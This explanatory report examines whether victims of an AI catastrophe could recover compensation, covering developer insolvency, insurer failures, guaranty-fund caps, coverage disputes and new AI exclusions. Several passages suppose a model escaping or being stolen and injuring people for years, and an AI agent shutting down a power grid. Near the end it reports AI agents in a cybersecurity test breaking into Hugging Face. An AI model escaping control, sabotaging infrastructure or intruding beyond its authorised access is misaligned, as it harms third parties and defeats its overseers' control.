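In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. Federal law limited BP's liability for economic losses to $75 million on top of clean-up costs, unless it had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. BP said it would not rely on the limit, and within two months it promised $20 billion for claims. By 2018 its total costs, including the clean-up and government penalties, reached about $65 billion.

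Insurance paid about 1 percent of this. BP mostly insured itself, and its captive insurer had a limit of $700 million. BP also tried to claim on $750 million of policies held by Transocean, the rig's owner, but the Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that they did not cover BP for the pollution from its well.

BP could pay because it was huge and profitable, with oil and gas fields around the world and earnings of about $17 billion in 2009. After the spill it suspended its dividend and sold tens of billions of dollars of assets, while most of its other operations carried on. It also had reasons to be generous, since the US government was threatening to make it pay and BP wanted to keep drilling in the Gulf of Mexico.

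Staying in business also gave BP time to pay. Its 2015 settlement with the federal government and five states was worth $20.8 billion, much of it payable over more than 15 years. Creditors can accept such terms from a company that expects to still be earning money then, but the same terms would be worthless from a company about to close.

### Most uncollected judgments are much smaller

Ordinary defendants rarely have BP's ability to pay. In *The Judgment-Proof Society* (2006), the legal scholar Stephen Gilles argued that much of the American population can avoid paying any part of a tort judgment that insurance doesn't cover. State laws protect some or all of a debtor's home and retirement savings, federal law limits how much of a person's wages a creditor can take, and bankruptcy cancels many of the remaining debts. Liability insurance normally doesn't cover injuries caused on purpose.

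Even defendants with good incomes often pay nothing beyond what their insurance covers. Hyman, Black and colleagues studied Texas medical malpractice cases in *Do Defendants Pay What Juries Award?* (2007). About three-quarters of the patients who won at trial received less than the jury's award plus interest, and policy limits explained more of the shortfall than any other factor. Doctors usually have houses and savings, so a lack of money doesn't fully explain why they don't pay the rest. Plaintiffs' lawyers often settle for the policy limit because pursuing more is slow and may not succeed.

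If someone uses an AI model to commit a large crime, they will probably be judgment-proof in Gilles's sense, and any insurance they have will probably exclude the crime. The victims' best hope of compensation may then be a claim against the developer, even if the developer is only slightly to blame.

### Which of these companies does an AI developer resemble?

Alphabet and Microsoft look most like BP because their other businesses could pay off a large award over many years. Anthropic also looks like BP if the award is $10 billion, but much less so if it is $500 billion, because it has no assets comparable to BP's oilfields to sell and no unrelated business that would keep earning money.

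A small AI start-up looks more like MMA. Its victims' recovery would depend on whether they could bring in richer defendants, such as the company that trained the underlying model, the cloud provider that ran it or the business that deployed it. Canadian Pacific's victory is a bad sign for claims against a company that merely handed work to an independent operator. But the other Lac-Mégantic defendants settled without a court ruling on their liability, and large technology companies might do the same to avoid years of hearings about deaths connected to their products.

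US law has since made such a deal harder to arrange. In the bankruptcy of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a bankruptcy plan cannot release third parties from claims by people who do not consent. Section 524(g) makes an exception only for asbestos. The Lac-Mégantic creditors approved their plan unanimously, with 3,879 votes, so the ruling might not have stopped them. But if an AI failure had millions of victims in dozens of countries, many would never answer a request for consent. A cloud provider would then be paying for only partial protection from lawsuits, so it would presumably offer less.

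If an award exceeds OpenAI's or Anthropic's cash, PG&E is the most useful comparison. Victims could receive shares and benefit if the business recovered. But an AI developer's customers can often switch to a rival in days, whereas PG&E's customers had to keep buying electricity from it.

A bankrupt developer would also need money to keep operating. Richter describes how MMA's railway kept running until its sale partly because the bankruptcy lawyers and accountants worked for almost a year without pay. OpenAI's losses are far too big to cover that way. New lenders might provide the money, but they would normally insist on being repaid before the victims. Without new money, the company would have to close or be sold quickly, and its models might bring in little if buyers feared the models would fail again.

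California wanted PG&E to stay in business, but a government might order an AI developer's models offline for good, which would make any shares paid to victims nearly worthless. Those victims would then have a financial reason to want the same models back online.

An AI case could also resemble the asbestos cases if a model were stolen or escaped, because copies still in circulation could injure people for years after the developer went bankrupt. A court would then have to decide how much of the developer's remaining money to reserve for people who had not yet been hurt, and it could easily reserve too little, as happened with Manville's trust.

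## When do insurers stay solvent after enormous losses, and when do they fail?

Whether an insurer can pay for a disaster depends more on its capital and its share of the losses than on the disaster's total size. Insurers paid about $40 billion after both the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Hurricane Katrina, and almost all of them survived. Yet $64 million of wildfire claims destroyed one Californian insurer.

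### How an insurer pays a very large claim

An insurer collects premiums in advance and uses them to pay the claims it expects in an ordinary year. It also holds reserves, which are its estimate of what it will have to pay for accidents that have already happened. The insurer owes that money to earlier claimants, so it can't use it to pay for a new disaster. It has to cover worse-than-expected losses with its capital (its assets minus everything it owes) or with payments from its reinsurers.

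US insurers cannot build up tax-deductible reserves for disasters that haven't happened yet, according to GAO's *Catastrophe Risk* (2005). Insurers in all six European countries GAO studied could. Some analysts doubted that these reserves would add much money overall, because insurers might hold less capital or buy less reinsurance. US insurers would therefore have to pay for the first AI catastrophe mainly from capital and reinsurance.

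Suppose an insurer with $500 million of capital sells a $300 million policy to each of ten AI developers. It keeps $50 million of each risk and reinsures the other $250 million. One full claim costs it $50 million, a tenth of its capital, but ten at once use up all $500 million. It also owes victims the other $2.5 billion whether or not its reinsurers pay, because reinsurance is a contract between insurers. If the reinsurers pay only 90 percent, the victims are $250 million short.

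The capital of the whole insurance industry is a misleading measure of what victims can collect, because only the insurers that sold the affected policies have to pay. One study reviewed in GAO's *Insurers' Ability to Pay Catastrophe Claims* (2000) modelled a $100 billion catastrophe and found that it would bankrupt a number of insurers, even though the industry as a whole had enough money.

### Two losses of about $40 billion

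Insurers had charged almost nothing for the risk of an attack like September 11. Hartwig (2002), in *September 11, 2001*, estimated their losses from the attacks at about $40 billion, spread across property, aviation, liability, life and workers' compensation insurance. By July 2002, only one reinsurer had failed, and no insurer that dealt directly with policyholders had.

Hartwig attributes this to how widely insurers had spread the risk. At least 119 of them had reported losses, and reinsurance had moved about $27 billion of the cost between companies. The 20 most exposed insurers bore about 80 percent of the loss and had almost $300 billion in combined capital, according to Insurance Journal (2001). Based on Hartwig's total, their share was about $32 billion, or 11 percent of their capital.

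Taisei Fire & Marine, a midsize Japanese insurer in a pool that reinsured airlines, failed after the September 11 attacks. It faced claims of 74.4 billion yen, about $600 million at the time, and owed 39.8 billion yen more than it had, according to The Japan Times' *Insurer Taisei folds in wake of Sept. 11* (2001). Taisei apparently didn't know how much risk the pool had taken on until the claims arrived (Insurance Journal, 2001).

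Insurers also had time to pay. Hartwig cites a forecast that they would pay half the total by the end of 2002 and more than a third in 2004 or later. Meanwhile, they could charge more, and commercial insurance prices rose by about 20 percent, according to *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11* (Lynch, 2026).

Lynch describes how Congress quickly capped the airlines' liability after September 11 and created a public fund, which paid $7 billion to victims and their families. Without the cap, the airlines' insurers might have owed billions more. The attacks are therefore good evidence that insurers can pay for destroyed buildings and lost business, but weaker evidence that they can pay damages for thousands of deaths.

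Catastrophes cost insurers $61.2 billion in 2005, including $41.1 billion from Hurricane Katrina. The industry could pay all of it without endangering its solvency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hurricanes and Disaster Risk Financing Through Insurance*. Ordinary home insurance excludes floods, so the government again carried part of the loss, paying about $16 billion through the federal flood insurance programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Hurricane Katrina* still concluded that the industry didn't have enough capital for a "mega-catastrophe".

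An insurer that survives an unexpected loss may refuse to cover that kind of loss again. Hartwig reports that nearly all reinsurers excluded terrorism when their contracts next came up for renewal. Victims of a second AI catastrophe could likewise have less insurance to claim on than victims of the first.

### Failures from concentration and low prices

Hurricane Andrew cost insurers $15.5 billion in 1992, much less than Katrina, but bankrupted far more of them. The Florida Senate's *Whether Florida's Insurance Laws are Adequate to Respond to the Next Major* (2000) counted ten failures, the GAO 11, and the Insurance Information Institute at least 16, according to Insurance Journal's *25 Years Later* (2017).

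Even State Farm, one of the two largest property insurers in Florida, needed money from its parent company to stay solvent after paying $3.6 billion in hurricane claims. According to the Florida Senate's researchers, the largest insurers then formed separate Florida companies so that another hurricane could not use up the parents' capital. A policy with a well-known insurer's name may therefore be backed only by a subsidiary's money, which would also matter to victims of an AI developer.

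Merced Property & Casualty was a small insurer with about $23 million in assets and many customers in Paradise, California. After the 2018 Camp Fire destroyed most of the town, Merced expected claims of up to $64 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). A judge let the state take over the company less than four weeks after the fire started.

| Failure | Size | Insurers that failed | What claimants received |
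|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Andrew, 1992 | $15.5 billion of insured losses | 10 to at least 16 | Over $499 million from Florida's guaranty fund, up to $300,000 per claim |
| Reliance, United States, 2001 | Largest US failure of a property and casualty insurer at the time | 1 | Capped payments from guaranty funds; others waited years for the liquidator |
| HIH, Australia, 2001 | Shortfall of up to A$5.3 billion | 1 group | A government scheme paid some claims in full and others at 90% |
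| Camp Fire, 2018 | Up to $64 million of claims on Merced | 1 | The state guaranty fund took over the claims, subject to its caps |
| Florida and Louisiana, 2021–2023 | Several hurricanes and years of rising costs | About 9 in Florida and 12 in Louisiana, with some overlap | Capped payments from guaranty funds |

Most of the Florida insurers in the last row failed before Hurricane Ian, the worst storm of those years, hit in September 2022. Five had failed that year by late August, according to Claims Journal's *Can the Florida Insurance Market Withstand a $100B Repeat of Hurricane Andrew?* (2022). Carrier Management blames Florida insurers' troubles on exaggerated roof claims, constant lawsuits and rising reinsurance prices, among other things. In Louisiana, the hurricanes themselves caused more of the insurers' troubles, especially Laura in 2020 and Ida in 2021.

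Reliance and HIH failed without a disaster. Reliance had sold workers' compensation and liability insurance too cheaply, while its parent company took hundreds of millions of dollars in dividends from it. HIH was Australia's second-largest general insurer, and a royal commission found that it failed mainly because it had set aside too little for claims. A liability insurer that underestimates claims looks profitable until they arrive, so it may keep selling at the same low prices for years.

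An insurer of AI catastrophes could easily make this mistake, because it would have no past catastrophes to calculate a price from. Competition could make it worse, since insurers sometimes charge too little to win customers, as Trout notes.

### Lloyd's of London and claims that arrived decades late

Lloyd's of London is a market in which groups called syndicates sell insurance. Until the 1990s the syndicates' money came from wealthy people known as Names, who pledged everything they owned to pay claims. Lloyd's still came close to collapse, largely because of American asbestos and pollution claims on decades-old policies.

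The policies covered injuries that happened during the policy year, no matter how much later the victim sued. If a worker breathed in asbestos in 1955 and fell ill in 1985, the manufacturer could claim on its 1955 policy. US courts often let it claim on the policies for the years in between as well. Pollution claims grew similarly after a 1980 federal law made companies pay to clean up old waste sites.

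Lloyd's way of closing its accounts moved these costs onto people who had joined long after the syndicates sold the policies. Each syndicate formally lasted one year. Usually after three years, its members paid the members of a later year to take over any claims that remained. If they expected £10 million of old claims, they might pay £10 million, and if the claims eventually came to £100 million, the latest members to take them over had to pay the other £90 million.

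Syndicates had also reinsured one another against catastrophes, so much of the risk they passed on came back to them. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, they passed the loss around the market so many times that the claims totaled about ten times the original loss.

Lloyd's lost about £8 billion for the years 1988 to 1992. Thousands of Names sued, and many could not or would not pay. In 1996 Lloyd's moved its liabilities from 1992 and earlier into a new company, Equitas, and offered the Names a settlement worth about £3.2 billion to reduce what they owed. About 95 percent of them accepted.

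Equitas was allowed to pay only part of each claim if its money ran short, but it never had to. In 2006 Berkshire Hathaway agreed to cover up to $13.9 billion of Equitas's future claims and expenses for about $7.1 billion. Policyholders, including asbestos companies and the trusts that took over their claims, therefore kept their cover. They kept it partly because thousands of people had backed it with their homes and savings. Most of Lloyd's capital now comes from companies with limited liability, so policyholders would have less to collect from in a similar crisis.

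Insurers can protect themselves against late claims by selling "claims-made" policies, which cover only claims reported during the policy period. These policies leave out people whose injuries come to light later. If someone stole an AI model and the model injured people five years later, the policy in force at the time of the theft might pay them nothing.

### Bond insurers and AIG in 2008

Bond insurers promise to make a borrower's payments if the borrower defaults. For decades they mainly insured the bonds of American states and cities. Few of these borrowers defaulted, and rarely at the same time, so the insurers could guarantee debt worth many times their own capital. By 2007 they insured more than $2 trillion of debt, including a growing amount backed by home loans.

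House prices then fell across the country, and the insured mortgage securities lost value together. The insurers lost their top credit ratings, which had been their main selling point. They sold little new insurance after that, so they had few new premiums to pay claims with.

Ambac, one of the largest bond insurers, paid claimants differently depending on what it had insured. In March 2010 its regulator in Wisconsin separated the most troubled policies, mainly on mortgage securities, from its other policies. Holders of municipal bonds continued to receive full payment, while claims on the separated policies went unpaid for two and a half years. Ambac then began paying 25 percent of those claims in cash and postponed the remainder.

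The insurance group AIG had made similar promises through a subsidiary that sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a debt goes bad. Many of these contracts required AIG to hand over cash as security if the debt lost value or if AIG's own credit rating fell. AIG therefore needed billions of dollars long before most of the losses were final. Its life insurers were also losing money on mortgage securities, which they had bought with much of the cash they received when they lent out their bonds.

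Rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September 2008, and it could not meet the demands for cash that followed. The Federal Reserve offered it a loan of up to $85 billion the next day, and government commitments eventually reached about $182 billion. The banks that had bought AIG's credit default swaps were paid in full, and its ordinary insurance policyholders were also paid. Most of its insurance subsidiaries had their own capital, and state regulators restricted the parent company's access to it.

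The government eventually recovered its money with a profit, so AIG was arguably short of cash more than assets. But that distinction would not have helped the banks if the government had refused to lend. Victims of an AI catastrophe could not rely on a similar rescue, because the government saved AIG to protect the financial system, and an AI insurer's failure might not threaten that system.

An insurer could repeat AIG's mistake by covering AI developers while investing in AI companies' shares or lending to data centres. A severe accident could then lead to claims and reduce the value of the insurer's investments at the same time. The risk is greater if a developer funds its own insurer with its own shares.

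### What would make an AI insurer likely to fail?

An AI insurer could share several of these weaknesses. The first is concentration, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. *How 9/11 changed the insurance sector*, from City St George's, argues that private insurance reaches its limits when too much of a loss falls on one insurer, even if the industry as a whole could afford it. An insurer that covered only frontier AI developers would have nearly all its risk in one place, as Merced did.

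Trout nevertheless favours a specialised insurer for a few large developers, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders), mainly because a specialist would have the knowledge and motive to make developers more careful. But a mutual could struggle to pay claims after a disaster. If it ran short and asked its members for more money, one of them would be the developer that caused the accident, and the others might be losing customers or facing claims from the same kind of failure. A later section covers how closely AI losses are linked.

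Reinsurance would help, as long as many companies outside the AI industry each took a small part of the risk. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center towers had $3.55 billion of cover from 22 insurers, an average of about $161 million each, according to Lynch. The insurers fought for years over how much they owed, but the claim did not bankrupt them. A regulator checking a $3 billion AI policy would want to know who the reinsurers were, how much AI risk each had already taken, and whether they had reinsured that risk with one another, as the Lloyd's syndicates did.

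### What victims get when the insurer fails

Every US state has a guaranty fund that pays some of a failed insurer's claims. Most states based theirs on the NAIC's *Property and Casualty Insurance Guaranty Association Model Act* (2009), which the association of state insurance regulators wrote. Under the model law, a fund works like this:

1. A court finds that the insurer is insolvent and orders its liquidation. The fund can then take over a claim if either the victim or the policyholder lives or is based in the state.
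2. The fund charges the other licensed insurers in the state up to 2 percent of their premiums a year. Insurers can usually pass the charge on to their customers.
3. The fund checks each claim against the original policy and pays up to a cap. It does not pay interest or punitive damages.
4. If the fund runs short, it pays everyone a proportion and the rest when more money comes in.
5. The fund can then try to recover what it paid from the failed insurer's assets. Claimants can usually ask the liquidator for anything the fund did not pay.

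State guaranty funds most commonly cap payments at $300,000 per claim, according to the *2025 Summary of Property and Casualty Insurance Guaranty Fund Statutes* from NCIGF, the funds' national association. The cap is $100,000 in Tennessee, generally $500,000 in California and Louisiana, $1 million in New York and about $5 million in Michigan.

Florida's fund could not pay even capped claims on time after Hurricane Andrew. It had $50 million in cash and could collect only $63 million that year and $68 million the next, which left it about $500 million short. By December 1992 it had run out of money while handling 18,000 claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Insurance Safety Net in Florida Needs Infusion* (1992). In a special session that month, the legislature let the fund borrow up to $500 million. Insurers repaid the debt through an extra charge that lasted into 1997, which they could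 add to their customers' premiums.

Victims of an AI developer might get nothing from guaranty funds. New and unusual risks are often covered by "surplus lines" insurers, which do not hold an ordinary licence in the state. Guaranty funds do not cover these insurers' policies, according to the NAIC's *Surplus Lines*, although it adds that such insurers have rarely failed. Captives do not usually belong to guaranty funds either.

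If a fund does apply, the exact wording of its rules can matter more than its stated cap. Suppose a bankrupt developer with a $300 million policy owes 1,000 people $1 million each, and its insurer has also failed.

| Which rule applies | Most that all victims can receive | Average per victim |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer is solvent after all | $300 million | $300,000 |
| NAIC model law, $500,000 per claimant | $300 million | $300,000 |
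| Funds' own model law, $10 million per policyholder | $10 million | $10,000 |
| Illinois cyber insurance rule, $500,000 per event | $500,000 | $500 |
| Surplus lines policy, no fund | $0 | $0 |

The $10 million limit comes from an NCIGF model law. The Illinois General Assembly's rule applies to cyber insurance and is the same however many people claim. It might also apply to AI insurance sold as an addition to a cyber policy. The rule could spread, since NCIGF (2026) has asked state legislators to add a per-event limit for cyber insurance to their own model law. Twelve states had adopted some wording on cyber insurance by March 2026.

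The second row of the table also assumes that the fund can raise $300 million. In 2000 Florida's fund could collect at most $121.6 million a year for insurance other than car insurance.

Many states also limit what their funds do for rich policyholders. The NAIC's optional rules apply to companies worth more than $50 million, which would include every frontier AI developer before an accident, and offer states three choices:

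- The fund pays the victims and recovers the money from the developer.
- The fund generally refuses to pay the victims unless the developer is bankrupt.
- The fund refuses only the developer's own claims, such as for damage to its property.

The second choice is less harsh than it looks, because victims of a solvent developer can still collect from the developer itself. Victims are worst off when a developer is short of money and fights the case for years without filing for bankruptcy, because neither the developer nor the fund would pay them during that time. California, Florida and New York have no such limit of their own. Illinois has one that applies to victims' claims against companies worth more than $25 million.

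The NAIC's model law on guaranty funds excludes surety bonds. If a developer posted a bond instead of buying insurance and the surety failed, no guaranty fund would cover victims in states that follow the model.

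## On what grounds can a solvent insurer refuse to pay?

A solvent insurer can still refuse a claim if it thinks its policy doesn't cover the loss. The drug company Merck had cover from some of the world's largest insurers when a cyberattack in June 2017 cost it about $1.4 billion. It did not settle with the last of those insurers until January 2024.

In a coverage dispute, the policyholder usually has to show first that the loss falls within the policy's basic promise, such as a promise to cover injuries caused by accidents. The insurer then has to prove that an exclusion applies. Courts interpret exclusions narrowly and settle ambiguities in the policyholder's favour, as the New Jersey Appellate Division explained in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). The usual reasoning is that the insurer wrote the contract and could have made it clearer.

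This rule is the policyholder's main reply to a refusal, but it may help frontier AI developers less than most policyholders, because some courts do not apply it when a large company negotiated the wording with its own brokers and lawyers.

### What the insurer can argue

Suppose a developer has a $300 million liability policy and its model causes $300 million of harm. The insurer could raise several objections:

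- An exclusion removes this kind of harm from the policy.
- The developer acted on purpose. Liability policies generally cover accidents, and courts disagree about whether a deliberate act with an unintended result counts as one.
- The developer's application was wrong. If it said that no model could reach the internet during testing, and one could, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy from the start and return the premium. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, note that policyholders often answer insurers' questionnaires incorrectly, sometimes deliberately.
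- The developer reported the claim too late. Missing the deadline in a claims-made policy usually ends the cover. For policies that cover injuries during the policy year, most US states require the insurer to show that the delay harmed it.
- The harm was one "occurrence", so the developer can collect only one limit.
- Legal costs have used up the money. General liability policies usually pay for lawyers on top of the limit, but cyber and professional liability policies often count legal bills against it. A $100 million defence would then leave $200 million for victims.

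Victims can lose their compensation because the developer submitted a false application or reported late. Some laws stop insurers from using such mistakes against victims, as a later section explains.

Four large disputes show how long these arguments can take and how differently they can end.

| Dispute | What was at stake | How long it took | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Center | $3.55 billion or twice that | October 2001 to May 2007 | Each side won in part |
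| Merck | About $1.4 billion | June 2017 to January 2024 | Merck in two courts, then a confidential settlement |
| Pandemic closures | Claims from hundreds of thousands of businesses | Seven months for the UK test case, years in the United States | Mostly policyholders in the UK and insurers in the United States |
| Meta | The cost of defending more than 5,000 complaints | November 2024 onwards | Insurers, but Meta has appealed |

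### One attack or two?

The $3.55 billion of cover on the World Trade Center applied to each occurrence. The leaseholder, Silverstein Properties, argued that two planes had hit two towers, so its insurers owed the full amount twice. The insurers replied that September 11 was a single attack.

Whether the World Trade Center attack counted as one event depended on the terms each insurer had accepted. When the planes hit, many of the insurers had signed only temporary agreements, and they had not all agreed to the same terms. Some had accepted a broker's form whose definition of "occurrence" made the attack a single event, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Insurance Coverage Observer* (2007). For insurers that had not accepted the form, a jury had to decide what the parties had meant by the word, according to GlobeSt's *Jury Must Decide Occurrence Issue* (2003).

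In 2004, one jury found that the World Trade Center insurers using the broker's form owed for one occurrence, and another found that nine other insurers could owe for two. Those nine had provided $1.1 billion of the $3.55 billion in coverage, according to a news report republished by the law firm Proskauer. A federal appeals court upheld both verdicts in 2006. PropertyCasualty360's *Appeals Court Upholds Different WTC Verdicts* (2006) reports that the judges saw no contradiction, because the insurers had made different agreements.

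The verdicts capped Silverstein's recovery at $4.68 billion (JURIST, *World Trade Center insurance settlement reached*, 2007). Insurers had already paid about $2.55 billion, and the last seven agreed in May 2007 to pay $2 billion more (Claims Journal, 2007), bringing the total to about 97 percent of the maximum. Silverstein also gave up a claim for $500 million in interest on the late payments, and the two sides had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on litigation.

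Counting occurrences could be even harder after an AI failure. Suppose a faulty model costs 1,000 businesses $300,000 each, for a total of $300 million. The developer's policy pays up to $50 million per occurrence, after the developer pays the first $1 million of each.

- If the fault is one occurrence, the insurer pays $50 million.
- If the losses come from three faulty updates of equal size and each update is an occurrence, it pays $150 million, provided the policy's total limit is high enough.
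- If each business's loss is a separate occurrence, it pays nothing, because no loss reaches $1 million.

Courts often look at how close together losses were in time and place when deciding whether to count them as one. In a New York case, part of a truck hit a bridge and came off, and related crashes soon followed. The court counted three accidents, according to Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Rules That Series of Related Events Constitutes Three Separate Accidents* (2015). But an AI model can make the same mistake in 50 countries over several months. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies should state what links such losses, for example whether similar errors caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss.

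### A cyberattack that was not a war

The NotPetya malware reached Merck through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Merck's property policies had a combined limit of $1.75 billion and expressly counted corrupted data as physical damage, so the attack fell within their basic coverage.

Most of the insurers still fighting the claim when it reached the appeal court had refused it in August 2018. They relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. Their consultant had concluded that the attackers were very probably working for Russia.

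A trial judge ruled for Merck in December 2021 without deciding whether Russia was responsible. He reasoned that the insurers knew cyberattacks had become more common but had kept virtually the same exclusion for years, so Merck could expect it to apply only to traditional warfare. The appeal court agreed in May 2023 that the exclusion didn't apply. The exclusion required some military action, according to Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023).

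By then many insurers had settled, and eight were still disputing about $700 million. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024) reported that those eight settled just before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case, so the court never ruled on the question.

Merck won because the wording was old, and insurers responded by changing it. The Lloyd's Market Association published four model exclusions for war and cyber war, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). A company whose policy contains one of the new clauses could easily lose a coverage dispute over a similar attack.

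### Why British businesses did better after Covid closures

When governments closed businesses in 2020, many owners filed insurance claims for lost income. Most US policies covered it only after "direct physical loss or damage" to property. Businesses filed more than 2,000 lawsuits, and most courts that ruled on the question decided that neither the virus nor a closure order caused such loss or damage. A few disagreed, including North Carolina's Supreme Court in December 2024.

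Many US policies also contained a virus exclusion, which the industry had drafted in 2006 after the SARS outbreak. Unlike the war clause in Merck's policies, this exclusion described the disaster that later happened.

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority brought a test case on a sample of policy wordings in June 2020, and the Supreme Court ruled mostly for policyholders in January 2021. These wordings covered closures caused by disease or government orders, often without requiring any damage, so British businesses did better largely because they had bought different cover.

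The UK case also shows that a regulator can settle thousands of similar disputes quickly. After a widespread AI failure, one early ruling on the common policy wordings would help victims, because few of them could afford to litigate for as long as Merck did.

### Negligent but not accidental

Liability insurers usually promise to pay for the policyholder's legal defense as well as any damages. The promise to defend is normally broader, because it applies whenever the policy might cover the claim. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that Meta's insurers did not have to pay even for its defense against thousands of lawsuits over its social media platforms.

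The suits allege that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive and that this harmed children. People suing on behalf of children had filed about 3,400 complaints, and school districts and local governments had filed about 1,700. Forty-three states had also sued. Meta's policies covered harm caused by an "accident". Meta argued that any harm was accidental because it had never meant to make children ill.

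Judge Sheldon Rennie, applying California law, disagreed in the Delaware Superior Court's *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026). He ruled that coverage required an accidental act by Meta, not just unintended harm. A misprint in an advertisement or a slip of a chainsaw would have qualified, but the complaints described deliberate design choices, so it made no difference that they called some of those choices negligent.

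A deliberate act can still lead to an accident if something unexpected and independent causes the harm. Meta argued that other people's posts met this test, but it lost on that point too.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta negligent in one of the cases. Meta asked Rennie to reconsider, and he refused in the Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026). He wrote that a company can be legally negligent without triggering insurance that covers only accidents. So victims can prove their case and still find that no liability policy applies. Rennie ruled only on defence costs, but an insurer with no duty to defend rarely has to pay damages.

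Tae Andrews, a lawyer who represents policyholders, accused Delaware's courts of "hollowing out" the duty to defend, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026). Meta appealed the ruling in June. The lawsuits could cost Meta and other social media companies up to $400 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026). The ruling apparently still stood on 1 December, when Flesch (2026), in *MVP*, credited one of the insurers' lawyers with the win.

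If other courts follow Rennie, general liability insurance could become much less useful to AI developers. A developer chooses how to train a model and when to release it, so a complaint that it released a dangerous model too early is about a deliberate act. A model that does something nobody wanted looks more like an accident, as when a chainsaw slips. But if the developer had warned of that behaviour in its own safety report, the insurer could argue that the harm was foreseeable.

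Accusing a developer of knowingly taking a terrible risk may help victims' lawyers win, and may bring punitive damages, but it also gives the insurer a reason not to pay.

Other policies may not cover a claim that a general liability insurer refuses. Most software companies rely on "errors and omissions" insurance for financial losses caused by faulty products, but it often excludes bodily injury, including emotional distress, according to Mondaq's *Insurance Coverage For Emerging AI And Social Media Liabilities*. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide, the developer's general liability insurer could deny that there was an accident, and its errors and omissions insurer could cite the bodily injury exclusion.

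### Policies that leave AI out

More than 90 percent of insured AI risk is under silent cover, meaning possible cover under policies that don't mention AI, according to figures from the broker Aon in Hindustan Times. The Merck case suggests that many of these policies should pay. An insurer that renewed a policy in 2026 without adding one of the AI exclusions now available would have trouble arguing that the old wording already excluded AI, which gives insurers a strong reason to add one.

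Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes the standard forms that most US commercial insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Form CG 40 47 removes coverage for both bodily injury and "advertising injury", which includes defamation, from general liability policies. Form CG 40 48 removes coverage only for advertising injury, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Only CG 40 47 would exclude a claim over a chatbot's fatal medical advice, but both forms would exclude a claim that the chatbot had defamed someone.

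The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code. This definition probably includes AI agents, because the models that run them produce text and code. Trout and colleagues think the definition works as an exclusion but object that it treats chatbots and agents as the same risk. Verisk is considering separate exclusions for agents.

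The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed a much broader clause that would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that merely incorporate it. CSIS points out that the insurer could refuse to pay even if the insured company had not used AI, as long as the person suing alleged that it had. For example, an accountant could lose cover if a client wrongly blamed a chatbot for a bad tax return.

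Such a clause leaves little ambiguity for a court to resolve in the policyholder's favour. An AI developer might argue instead that the exclusion removes nearly all the cover it paid for, since all its products use AI. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce exclusions for that reason, but this argument is harder to win than one based on ambiguity.

More than 60 insurers asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions in 2026, and regulators have approved over 80 percent of the requests. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG, for example, says it has no plans to use the one it filed. Policyholders may not notice a new exclusion, because it can arrive among the renewal papers without a separate warning. Some insurers cover AI losses but cap the payout at a small fraction of the policy limit.

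An October 2025 study by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance. CSIS counts 112 combinations, of which 90 were excluded, nine had limited cover and 13 had cover available. The count makes the gap look bigger than it is, because it includes combinations that no company would expect to be covered, such as a factory accident under employment insurance. Cover was still available for bodily injury and property damage caused by defective AI, the harms that matter most after a deadly accident, but CG 40 47 removes cover for those harms.

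In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in a letter that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and lead to more disputes. It said it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. Marsh represents buyers, so its objection is expected, but it can also move a lot of business. It accepted that agents pose new risks that brokers, insurers and clients will have to work out together.

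### Exclusions written for catastrophes

A policy that covers AI by name may still exclude the worst disasters. Cyber policies commonly exclude war, attacks by states and failures of critical infrastructure, and general liability policies have excluded most nuclear accidents for decades. A frontier AI catastrophe could easily involve one of these. If a foreign government stole a model and used it to attack hospitals, the hospitals' insurers could cite the state-attack exclusion. Cyber insurers might also use the infrastructure exclusion to refuse claims from businesses that lost electricity because an AI agent shut down a power grid.

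Trout and colleagues recommend that, at least for now, insurers of businesses that use AI also exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply more than 80 percent of the business market, so a failure in one model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. They want separate insurance, perhaps through a dedicated pool, to cover these losses instead.

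Until that insurance exists, the exclusion would protect insurers by leaving their customers without cover for the largest failures. It would also cause disputes. The same report acknowledges that, without good technical records, it is often impossible to tell whether the model made a mistake or the customer set it up badly. A business could spend years arguing with its insurer about that while also trying to prove its case against the developer.

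### Who could claim for the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither company's insurance policies appear to be public, so the table below uses wording common in each type of policy.

| Policy | What it might pay for | What might defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's cyber insurance | Investigating the intrusion, restoring systems and lost income | An AI exclusion or a low cap on AI losses |
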